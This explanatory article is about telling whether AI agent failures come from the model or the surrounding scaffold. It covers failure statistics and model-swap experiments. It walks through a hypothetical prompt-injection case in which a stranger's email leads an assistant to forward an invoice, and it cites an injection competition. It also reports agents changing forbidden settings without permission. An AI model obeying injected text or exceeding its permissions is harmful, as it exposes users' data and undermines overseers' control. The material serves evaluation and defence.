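# Attributing AI agent failures to the model or to the scaffold around it

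## What makes up an AI agent, and what attributing a failure means

An AI agent combines a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with ordinary software that turns some of the model's output into actions, such as editing a file or sending an email. When an agent does something wrong, the cause may lie in the model, in the surrounding software, or in how the two fit together. These causes are hard to tell apart because the model's only input is what the software supplies, and most of what the software does depends on the model's latest output. A fault in one therefore soon shows up in the other.

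### Model, scaffold and environment

The model is the trained network. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that existing definitions don't clearly separate a model from a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Inside an agent, the model only receives a context (all the material that goes into one call) and returns either text or a structured request to use a tool.

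The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the software that builds the context, carries out the tool calls, stores memory and decides when to retry or stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* separates them, using "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop, but the distinction matters little for explaining a failure.

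The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as mailboxes, files, websites and other people's services. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write an agent as $H[M]$, a model $M$ running inside a harness $H$, and leave the environment and the criteria for success outside $H[M]$. Tools are partly in the scaffold and partly in the environment. A tool's description and the code that executes a call belong to the scaffold, while the mail server or database that the call reaches belongs to the environment.

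A model provider trains the model and supplies it, usually through an API (an interface that other programs can call). An integrator builds a product by putting a model into a scaffold with tools and permissions. One company can be both, as OpenAI and Anthropic are with their own coding agents. The EU's AI Act has a similar term for an integrator, "downstream provider", which Article 3 defines as a firm that integrates an AI model into a system, whether the model is its own or comes from another firm under contract. The Act does not define agents. According to the European Commission, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, and the existing rules for both apply to it.

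The company that supplies a model may also supply part of the scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles a prompt. The program on the user's machine sends instructions, tool definitions and a list of messages. OpenAI's server arranges these into the final prompt and controls the content of the system message, which has the highest priority. An integrator who buys a model through this kind of interface therefore also gets a small amount of scaffold that they do not control.

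### One turn of the loop

Suppose a small company sells an email assistant that runs on another firm's model and has two tools, one for reading mail and one for forwarding it. The company hires a red team, people who attack a product to find its weaknesses. The red team emails a test mailbox from an unknown address. The message looks like a delivery query but includes a request to forward the latest supplier invoice to the sender. When the mailbox's user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, it writes the summary but also forwards the invoice to the stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions in text it should only read.

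Zhang and colleagues divide the scaffold into six interfaces, called observe, context, control, act, update and govern. This division closely follows an earlier survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The email case passes through all six interfaces.

The mail server first returns a raw signal $x_t$, a message with headers, formatting and perhaps an attachment. Observe converts it into an observation $o_t$ that the model can use. It might strip the formatting, cut a long message short or drop the sender's address. Context then selects and arranges the material for the next call: the system prompt, which holds the integrator's standing instructions, the user's goal $g$, the tool descriptions, the observations so far and whatever the scaffold has kept in its memory $\mu_t$. The model receives the resulting context $c_t$ and produces an output $y_t$:

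$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means the model draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to a forwarded invoice in one run and a harmless summary in the next.

At this point the model's output is only a proposal, in this case a request to call the forwarding tool with a message number and the stranger's address. Act parses the proposal and maps it to an operation on the mail server. Govern enforces permissions, budgets and validation checks, and can block the operation. If Govern allows it, an action $a_t$ reaches the environment and changes it, here by putting the invoice in the stranger's inbox. Update records the result in memory, which becomes $\mu_{t+1}$. Control then determines whether to call the model again, retry after an error, ask the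 user a question or end the run.

Codex runs the same cycle. Bolin explains that the model either requests a tool call or produces a final message; after a tool call, the program appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before a final message ends the turn. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is an opaque encrypted record. In an email assistant with this design, a stranger's sentence that enters the context at step 3 is still there at step 40. After the conversation is shortened, an investigator may no longer be able to tell from a local log what the model was working from.

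What counts as a failure also depends on the difference between proposing an action and carrying it out. If Govern had refused to send the invoice, the model would have made the same mistake, but nobody would have lost anything. The assistant's closing message doesn't establish what happened either, since it could describe the summary and leave out the forwarding. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may report a booking, but the outcome is whether the database contains one.

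### Where the fault in the email assistant might lie

The red team's finding, "the assistant forwarded an invoice to a stranger", is compatible with quite different faults.

- The model may be at fault. Training may not have taught it to separate a request from its user from a request that merely appears in a document.
- The system prompt may invite the error. Perhaps it tells the assistant to "handle routine requests in incoming mail" and says nothing about unknown senders.
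- The tool design may be too permissive. The forwarding tool accepts any address and asks nobody for confirmation, or it is available during a task that only requires reading.
- The memory may mislead the model. Last week the user approved one forwarded invoice, to an accountant, and the scaffold stored this as "user approves forwarding invoices".
- The loop may have pushed the run too far. The model finished its summary and stopped, and an automatic rule then prompted it to look for any tasks still open in the mail.

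A failure may also come from the combination of model and scaffold. Suppose training has taught the model to distrust text inside one kind of marker, but the scaffold wraps incoming mail in another kind. The model would have passed the test in a different scaffold, and a different model might have passed in this one. Zhang and colleagues found that the best scaffold changes with the model and the task, and they treat a model's ability to use a given scaffold as separate from its ability to do the task.

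Several of these can be true of the same run. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. System factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding) predispose an agent to fail, and contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information it encounters) trigger the failure. Together these produce what the paper calls a cognitive error, such as misreading a request, which is the cause closest to the harm. One of the paper's examples closely resembles the email case: a prompt injection leads an agent to send private data to a third party. Weak input sanitisation is a system factor, and the web page with the malicious text is a contextual one. The paper concedes that the categories sometimes overlap, and advises analysts to put a factor in whichever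 category best points to a remedy. This is sensible for repair but less helpful for identifying which component failed, because the most useful remedy may be somewhere other than where the error occurred.

### Four questions inside "whose fault was it?"

People who ask whose fault a failure was may want to know where the first error occurred, what change would have prevented the failure, who can make such a change most easily, or who is accountable for the harm. In the email case, these four questions can each have a different answer.

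Finding the first error requires both the record and a standard of correct behaviour for each part. Suppose the record shows that Context pasted the stranger's message in among the user's own instructions without marking it as outside text, and that the model then proposed the forwarding. If the integrator's specification requires such a mark, the first error is the missing mark. If no specification mentions one, the scaffold did what its builder intended, and the first error is the model's proposal.

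A failure can usually be prevented in more than one way. The invoice would have been safe if the model had ignored the stranger's line. It would also have been safe with a confirmation step, a list of permitted recipients, or a scaffold that withholds the forwarding tool while the assistant is only summarising. Any one of these would have been enough, so finding that one works does not show that the others would have failed. It also does not show where the error began, because a confirmation step can stop a mistake that the model made.

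The easiest repair depends on how many products are counted. For this one product, the integrator can add a confirmation step with little work, while the provider would have to change a model that many other customers use. Across all the products that run on the same model, one improvement in training may take less work than adding hundreds of separate confirmation steps, each of which also requires an extra click from users.

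Who must answer for a failure depends on law, contracts and what each firm promised, as well as on how the failure happened. Sometimes responsibility falls on the firm that built the part that caused the failure. In the AlienChat case in China, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the output. But the email assistant's integrator has a contract with the customer, and may therefore have to answer for an error in a model that it did not train and cannot alter.

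### One failed run and a difference in failure rates

Suppose the red team repeats the attack 100 times and the assistant forwards the invoice in 12 runs. The company puts a different model into the same scaffold, and the number falls to 4. (These figures are invented too.) Unless the drop was due to chance, the change of model explains it, because the scaffold stayed the same. But in all 16 failures the forwarding tool accepted an outside address without confirmation, and requiring confirmation might well have prevented every one. A factor that stays constant can therefore be a cause of each failure even though it explains none of the difference between the two failure rates.

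It is also unsafe to assume that the cause of one failure explains the others. Even if an investigator proves that the misleading note in memory caused the model to forward the invoice in one run, such notes might account for most of the 12 failures or only that one. Anthropic runs several trials of each task because outputs vary, and checking a repair requires repeated trials for the same reason. An assistant that fails in 12% of independent runs still has about a 28% chance of getting through ten in a row without a failure, so ten clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that the repair worked.

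### What a wrong attribution costs

If the fault lies in the scaffold, the company can pay to replace the model and still have the same problem. Users seem prone to blaming the model for scaffold faults. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that people who find a coding agent worse after an update to its harness typically blame the model.

A case from the spring of 2026 shows how that can go wrong. Users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products, chiefly the coding agent Claude Code, and found the API unaffected. On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. On March 26 it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session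 had sat idle for an hour. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. The lower default and the bug both affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a user who switched from Opus to Sonnet within Claude Code in early April was still exposed to both. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, concluded that the models were not to blame. That is right about what had changed, but Anthropic added the line on length because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so a model's trait was part of the cause even in this fairly clear case.

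The opposite mistake is harder to notice because the test stops failing. Suppose the email company blocks forwarding to unknown addresses and closes the finding as a scaffold fault, when the model actually follows instructions from almost any text it reads. The invoices are now safe, but the model's provider never hears about the problem. Another firm then builds a calendar assistant on the same model, and a line in a stranger's invitation is enough to make it share the user's calendar.

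## The logic and statistics of splitting blame between model and scaffold

Blaming the model or the scaffold for a failure means claiming that the agent would have done better with a different one. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so a single rerun can't test that claim. The claim has to be about how often the agent fails.

### Failure rates and single failures

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on 500 programming tasks. They made ten passes over the tasks at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, or word fragment, that it writes. The share of solved tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical passes, depending on the configuration.

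Temperature 0 should remove chance, but rounding differences and the way servers group requests can still change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then diverged at the 94th, with "let me search" in one run and "let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

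This happens on many tasks. The coding model DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold its developers used for training, solved 34% of the tasks on an average single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 53% at least once and only 16% every time. It therefore solved roughly 37% on some attempts but not others, and on those tasks an investigator's view of what the agent can do would depend on which attempt they saw.

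Lowering the temperature to make a failure easier to reproduce can also change how the agent behaves. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Partly for this reason, Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce noise.

Let $p(m,h)$ be the probability that model $m$ in scaffold $h$ fails on a given kind of task. To attribute failures, we ask how $p$ would change with a different $m$ or $h$ if the tasks, permissions and budget stayed the same. It's easy to change one of these by accident. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) lists extra guidance, more computation and more chances to repair an error as factors that can each change success. If a new scaffold also allows twice as many steps, the extra steps alone may explain a fall in the failure rate.

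### Two models in two scaffolds

Suppose a company has an agent that files expense claims. It runs model A in scaffold X. The company tries a second model, B, and a second scaffold, Y, in every combination and on the same kinds of claim, with enough runs that chance hardly matters. These are the (invented) failure rates:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 12% | 8% |

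Replacing only the model removes 28 points of failure, and replacing only the scaffold removes 30. Replacing both removes 32. If the separate effects simply added up, the two changes together would remove 58 points, which is more than the 40 there were to begin with. The effects must therefore overlap, and the size of the overlap is the interaction:

$$I = p(A,X) - p(A,Y) - p(B,X) + p(B,Y) = 40 - 10 - 12 + 8 = 26 \text{ points}$$

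Changing the model removes 28 points in scaffold X and only 2 in scaffold Y, which gives the same number.

A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. When the claims server is busy, it returns an error code. Scaffold X pastes the raw code into the context, and model A treats it as a receipt. Scaffold Y converts the code into a statement that the claim has not gone through. Model B interprets even the raw code correctly. Switching to either scaffold Y or model B fixes these runs, so whichever change is made second has few failures left to fix.

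A company that tried only the model swap would find that it removed 70% of the failures (28 of 40 points). With only the scaffold swap, it would get 75%. Both figures are right. Since they add up to 145%, at least 45% of the original failures must be ones that either replacement alone would have prevented, assuming that each failed run has a definite answer to what would have happened instead. (Philosophers have their own accounts of such joint causes.)

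Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, treat a two-by-two grid of models and scaffolds as the smallest valid design for separating the model's influence from the scaffold's. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the task order, the scoring script and the stopping rules. Three of the four cells are not enough to calculate the interaction between model and scaffold.

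A scaffold change can also help one model and harm another. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) gave tool-using agents an extra prompt to evaluate their own work after each step. On a set of multi-step questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.284 to 0.212, while a 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The prompt's average effect across the two models is zero, which describes neither model. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, because Liu ran the larger model only once and ten repetitions with the smaller one gave a drop of about 0.04.

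The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If either of two changes alone cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20%, and both together cut it to 10%, the formula gives an interaction of 10 points, even though each change halves the failure rate with or without the other. A large interaction can also leave the ranking unchanged. In the expense example, model B is better in both scaffolds, and scaffold Y is better with both models.

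### The Shapley split

Sometimes people want shares that add up, for instance to divide the cost of a repair. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. To calculate it, one replaces the parts one at a time, notes how much each replacement changes the result, and averages over every possible order. With two parts there are only two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \frac{28 + 2}{2} = 15, \qquad \phi_{\text{scaffold}} = \frac{30 + 4}{2} = 17$$

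The shares add up to the 32 points that the two replacements remove together. Each share equals that replacement's separate effect minus 13 points, which is half of the 26-point overlap.

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) claims to be the first to apply Shapley values to the components of a language-model agent. Each added component doubles the number of configurations, so Liu needed results from all 32 combinations of five scaffold components to calculate exact values. A component's share can be negative. On the multi-step questions, tool use had a value of +0.177 and planning had a value of −0.029, so adding planning made the small model's agent worse on average.

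Halving the overlap is a convention that treats both orders as equally relevant, which they often aren't. A company that cannot change its model gains 30 points from the new scaffold, so it has no use for the figure of 17.

The split also depends on what the company compares its agent with. The 8% of runs that fail even with model B in scaffold Y are attributed to neither part, because that pairing is the reference. Suppose the company had tried scaffold Z instead of Y, and that in Z model A failed 30% of runs and model B failed 8%. Replacing both parts would still cut the failure rate by 32 points, but the model's share would now be 25 points and the scaffold's 7, even though model A and scaffold X are the same as before.

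A Shapley split also depends on how finely the agent is divided. Suppose Y differs from X in its error messages and its retry rule, and either difference alone would bring the rates down to Y's level. If the company counts these as separate parts, the three shares come to about 10.7 points each, and the model's share drops from 15 points to 10.7 only because of how the parts were counted. For these reasons, a Shapley split is best read next to the table it came from.

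### Splitting the variance

Researchers who test many models and scaffolds often ask how much of the variation in results goes with each. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give the decomposition for benchmark scores, and for failure rates it reads:

$$\operatorname{Var}(p) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_m\big[\mathbb{E}_h\, p(m,h)\big]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_h\big[\mathbb{E}_m\, p(m,h)\big]}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big[\Delta(m,h)\big]}_{\text{interaction}}$$

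The model part is the variance between the models' average failure rates, where each average runs over all the scaffolds. The scaffold part is the same thing with the roles exchanged. The last part uses the residual $\Delta$, which is the amount by which a pairing departs from what the averages predict:

$$\Delta(m,h) = p(m,h) - \bar p(m,\cdot) - \bar p(\cdot,h) + \bar p(\cdot,\cdot)$$

In the expense example, models A and B average 25% and 10%, scaffolds X and Y average 26% and 9%, and the overall average is 17.5%. Each residual is 6.5 points above or below zero. The model, scaffold and residual parts are therefore $7.5^2 = 56.25$, $8.5^2 = 72.25$ and $6.5^2 = 42.25$ squared points, or 33%, 42% and 25% of the total.

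If scaffold Z replaces Y, the model's share rises to 92%, the scaffold's share falls to 7% and the interaction's share falls to 1%. The shares describe only the models and scaffolds chosen for the test, not agents in general.

Published crossed experiments disagree in just this way. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. They used three models of very unequal ability and two common scaffold designs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found the scaffold far more important, but they chose three models with nearly equal leaderboard scores and built their three scaffolds to differ. Both results can be correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the variance due to scaffolds depends on how one samples them, and that no standard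 for this exists yet.

Their summary figures also need care, because each includes the whole interaction. They report the average variance across scaffolds within each model and the average variance across models within each scaffold. In the expense example, these would be 114.5 and 98.5 squared points, which add up to 213, more than the total variance of 170.75.

Looking at the individual residuals often helps. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues calculate them for the share of runs that end normally with a result the evaluator can score. For the model Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, the residual was −17.6 points on a programming benchmark and +14.4 on a benchmark of long-context planning. The average over all six benchmarks was +0.1, which on its own would suggest an ordinary pairing.

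### How many runs a comparison needs

So far the failure rates have been exact. In practice an investigator estimates each one from $n$ runs, and the estimate has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). Under a normal approximation, the number of independent runs needed in each cell is

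$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses this kind of approximation and offers a simulation for outcomes that are not independent.

Distinguishing a 40% failure rate from a 12% one takes about 35 runs per cell, while distinguishing 10% from 8% takes about 3,200, because the number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap. To find out whether scaffold Y alone (10%) is better than model B alone (12%), the company would need about 3,800 runs of each. With a difference that small, it would do better to choose based on price.

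The interaction is harder to measure than a single difference because it combines the errors of four estimates. With 35 runs per cell, the 95% confidence interval around the 26-point interaction would run from about 2 to 50 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction, an evaluator would need about 60 runs per cell, or 240 in total.

Small experiments mislead in two ways. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) stresses that failing to find a difference between two systems is not evidence that they are equal. It adds that weak experiments tend to exaggerate the differences they do find. For example, the true gap between models A and B in scaffold Y is 2 points, but with 35 runs per cell, an observed gap would have to be about 13 points to be significant.

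Splitting blame is harder when an automated search produces the scaffold, because two searches by the same method can produce scaffolds of different quality. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates how many complete searches per method are needed to detect a gap between two methods, using gap sizes drawn from the margins reported in nine papers on such methods. A gap of 1.2 points, the lower quartile of those margins, requires 33 to 181 searches per method, depending on the benchmark. A gap of 6.6 points requires 2 to 6.

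### Paired tasks and repeated runs

An investigator can often save runs by giving both configurations the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of this shared difficulty. If the two configurations' scores on $n$ tasks have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $r$, the variance of the average difference $D$ is

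$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\left(s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r\,s_1 s_2\right)$$

An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term, so it overstates the uncertainty whenever the same tasks are difficult for both configurations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that a paired analysis can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can.

Suppose again that models A and B run in scaffold Y, and that out of every 100 tasks both fail on 7, only A fails on 3 and only B fails on 1. The failure rates are still 10% and 8%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the four tasks in every 100 on which the models differ. The company now needs about 780 tasks, with each model run once per task, instead of 3,200 runs of each model.

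Pairing works only if both configurations face the same task. Jarmak describes one of her own experiments, in which one arm altered the code repository before presenting it to the agent and the other did not. She treated the pairing as invalid even though the task labels matched. Pairing also doesn't help when there is only one task, as when a red team sends the same malicious email 100 times.

Repetition causes a different problem. Five runs on one task are not worth as much as single runs on five tasks, because all five share whatever is peculiar about that task. If each task gets $K$ runs, Miller recommends averaging the runs within each task first and then calculating the error across the $n$ task averages:

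$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is the variation in difficulty between tasks, which repetition cannot reduce, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variation between runs of the same task. In Miller's worked example, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ 1/6. With these values, five runs on each of seven tasks, 35 in total, give only as much information as 15 independent runs.

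Which kind of variation matters depends on the question. A red team that only wants to know how often one particular email succeeds can treat its repeated runs as independent, but the result applies only to that email. Bjarnason and colleagues' advice that nine runs per agent will usually detect a 2-point improvement is limited in the same way. Each of their runs is a pass over all 500 tasks, so nine make 4,500 attempts per configuration. The formula for independent attempts would require close to 9,000 at a success rate of about one third. Their figure is lower because every pass uses the same tasks, so it leaves out the uncertainty about other tasks.

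Resampling by task is a convenient way to get a confidence interval for quantities like the interaction. The analyst draws tasks at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, and keeps all of each drawn task's runs in every configuration. The analyst then recalculates the interaction, repeats the procedure many times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues do this 2,000 times with four runs per task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because rewordings of one question are not independent. Fifty rewordings of one malicious email should likewise count as one attack.

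Resampling cannot make up for having very few tasks or runs to draw from. Jarmak cites an experiment in which the method gave false alarms about 10% of the time with fewer than ten runs, instead of the nominal 5%.

### Why a single rerun proves little

Suppose the expense agent, with model A in scaffold X, fails on a claim, and that the rates in the table hold for that claim. If an engineer reruns the agent on the claim with nothing changed, it has a 60% chance of succeeding, so the engineer will probably not reproduce the failure.

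The engineer now moves model A to scaffold Y, and the run succeeds again. This is weak evidence that X was the problem. A success had a 90% chance if Y lowers the failure rate to 10%, and a 60% chance if the scaffold makes no difference, so the result favours the scaffold explanation by only 1.5 to 1. Starting from even odds, eight successes in a row would raise the odds to about 26 to 1.

A failure in scaffold Y would be stronger evidence, favouring the view that the scaffold makes no difference by 4 to 1. It would still mislead the engineer in one run out of ten, because model A fails that often in Y even though switching from X to Y removes three quarters of its failures. Such a failure establishes only that model A can fail without scaffold X.

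## Experiments that change the model and keep the scaffold

An engineer who suspects that the model caused a failure can run the same tasks with a different model in the same scaffold. Many scaffolds let the user choose the model with a single setting, so engineers often try this model swap first. The results are easy to misread because other things tend to change along with the model.

### Running a model swap

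Take the expense agent again, with model A in scaffold X. A careful swap has five steps.

1. Record the exact version of scaffold X, including its system prompt, tool descriptions and retry rule, and turn off automatic updates.
2. Choose a set of claims, and reset the claims server to the same state before each run.
3. Give both models the same tools, permissions and budget.
4. Run models A and B several times on every claim, alternating between them.
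5. Compare the models claim by claim, noting how each failed run went wrong.

Models differ in speed and price, so the choice of budget affects the comparison. A slow model gets fewer steps than a fast one under a one-hour limit, and more time under a limit on steps. The sensible choice is the limit the product will have.

The company needs to run Model A again even if it has plenty of old runs, because the provider may have changed the model since then. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report that the hosting company Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the newer version was released. They also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts, could serve one call at a lower numerical precision than the next.

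Comparing results claim by claim can show whether two models fail on the same claims, which the overall failure rate can't. Suppose each model fails on 10 of 50 claims. If the failures were unrelated, the models would share about two failed claims (10 × 10 / 50). If they share nine, something about those claims, or about how the scaffold presents them, probably makes both models fail. If they share only one or two, each model has its own weaknesses, and the swap has replaced one set of failures with another.

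### What each result supports

A failure that persists across very different models points to the scaffold, the tools or the task. Kapoor and colleagues found a clear case in AssistantBench, a set of web research questions. When an agent could not find the information, the benchmark's instructions were to return an empty answer, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and set a flag to "false". Some models therefore wrote an explanation of why they were giving up, which the benchmark scored as an answer. Any other model in that agent would have received the same two instructions.

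A failure that persists across models may still come from the models, though, because they can share a weakness. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which people attacked 13 models. One group of nearly identical attack texts succeeded against nine of the models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way all these models learn to follow instructions. To confirm that a persistent failure comes from the scaffold, someone has to change the scaffold and see the failure go away.

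If the failure disappears with the new model, the swap shows only that some other model can avoid it with the same scaffold. In the earlier expense example, model B correctly interpreted the raw error code that model A had taken for a receipt. Scaffold X was still pasting raw error codes into the context, and a third model might misinterpret them too.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) partly because published results rarely let anyone compare models in the same scaffold. HAL covers nine models from 2024 and 2025 and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Earlier researchers had run four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

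The HAL harness is a program that launches, records and scores runs, and it accepts many agent scaffolds. Using one such program for every model removes some false differences between models. For example, an agent may hit its provider's request limit and stop without reporting an error. A benchmark would normally count this as a wrong answer and attribute the failure to the model.

Kapoor and colleagues ran the models in two scaffolds on three benchmarks. The results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repair tasks, show how much the effect of swapping models can depend on the scaffold. The two scaffolds used there were SWE-Agent, which is designed for software repair, and a generalist scaffold that the researchers built for use across benchmarks.

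| Model | Solved in generalist scaffold | Solved in SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 46% |
| o3 | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 24% |

In the generalist scaffold, o3 failed every task, and switching to Opus 4.1 raised the score by 42 points. A company that tested only this scaffold would probably have concluded that o3 couldn't repair software. In SWE-Agent, the same switch raised the score by 8 points. That gap could easily be chance, because each score comes from a single pass over 50 tasks, and a score near 50% has a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. Since o3 solves 46% of the same tasks elsewhere, its 0% looks more like an incompatibility than a lack of skill, although the scores alone don't show what was incompatible.

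Which model scores higher can also depend on the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, GPT-5 scored 42% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 37% in the SeeAct scaffold, but in the Browser-Use scaffold GPT-5 scored 32% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40%. These gaps are modest and again come from single runs.

Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search 1,634 run records for obstacles outside the model's control, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. It flagged at least one in 56% of the failed runs on AssistantBench, 44% on SciCode (scientific programming) and 40% on CORE-Bench (reproducing published research). Among successful runs, the shares were 2%, 28% and 11%. The AssistantBench gap is partly a result of the rule used there, which flagged only runs that ended without a final answer. The researchers caution that removing an obstacle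 might only have exposed the next error. Checking this would have meant correcting each problem and restarting the run from the point of failure, which they could not afford.

### Incident-Arena and the limits of comparing whole agents

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to repair a faulty business application, such as a chat service or an online shop, while simulated customers kept using it. They tested ten configurations on 20 tasks, with three runs per task at every reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 runs. Nine of the models ran in their own developer's scaffold, such as Codex for OpenAI's models. The tenth, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

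The configurations solved between 26% and 59% of the tasks and tended to fail in different ways. With the two GPT-6 models, the agent never declared the repair finished in a quarter to a third of the failed runs, compared with less than a tenth for most other configurations. Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 were among five models that more often changed settings without permission.

Fu and colleagues attribute these habits to the pairing of model and scaffold rather than to the model alone, and write that their experiment "does not isolate strictly the model's contribution". This is the right reading of a comparison between, say, Grok 4.7 in Grok Build and GPT-6 in Codex, because both the model and the scaffold differ.

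Some of their data come closer to a model swap. Four OpenAI models ran in the same version of Codex, with success rates from 28% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Terra changed forbidden settings in a quarter to a third of its failures, compared with about a tenth for the other three. Codex alone can't explain that difference, because it was the same for all four. In one version of Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 44% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36% and GLM-5.3 solved 31%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54%, but in a slightly later version, so a strict comparison would leave it out. All these rates are rough because there were only 20 tasks.

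Changing the scaffold may fix even a failure that occurs mostly in one or two models. Fu and colleagues list as a limitation that agents had no clock and mostly relied on time signals from the environment. A clock tool might have helped the GPT-6 models finish within the hour.

### What else changes with the model

The most common confound is a prompt that engineers have tuned to the old model. Over months of complaints, a system prompt accumulates corrections for that model's habits, like the line on answer length that Anthropic added because Opus 4.7 was wordy. The replacement model then gets corrections for habits it doesn't have. Models can also interpret the same instruction differently. HAL reports that Claude Opus 4.1 followed AssistantBench's instruction not to guess so strictly that it sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information.

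Leaving the prompt alone shows what would happen if the company changed models today. Tuning the prompt the same amount for each model, using claims outside the test, gives a better idea of which model would do best in the long run. The two methods can favour different models, so a report of a swap should state which one the engineers used.

Tool calls cause similar trouble. A model may have learned to request tools in one format while the scaffold uses another, and developers train some models together with a particular scaffold. Models also differ in the parameters they accept. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that tells a model where to stop writing, and several scaffolds that relied on it broke. Engineers can check for such problems by counting how many of each model's tool calls the scaffold rejects or fails to parse. If most of model B's failures begin with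 a rejected call, the swap has mainly tested whether model B is compatible with the scaffold.

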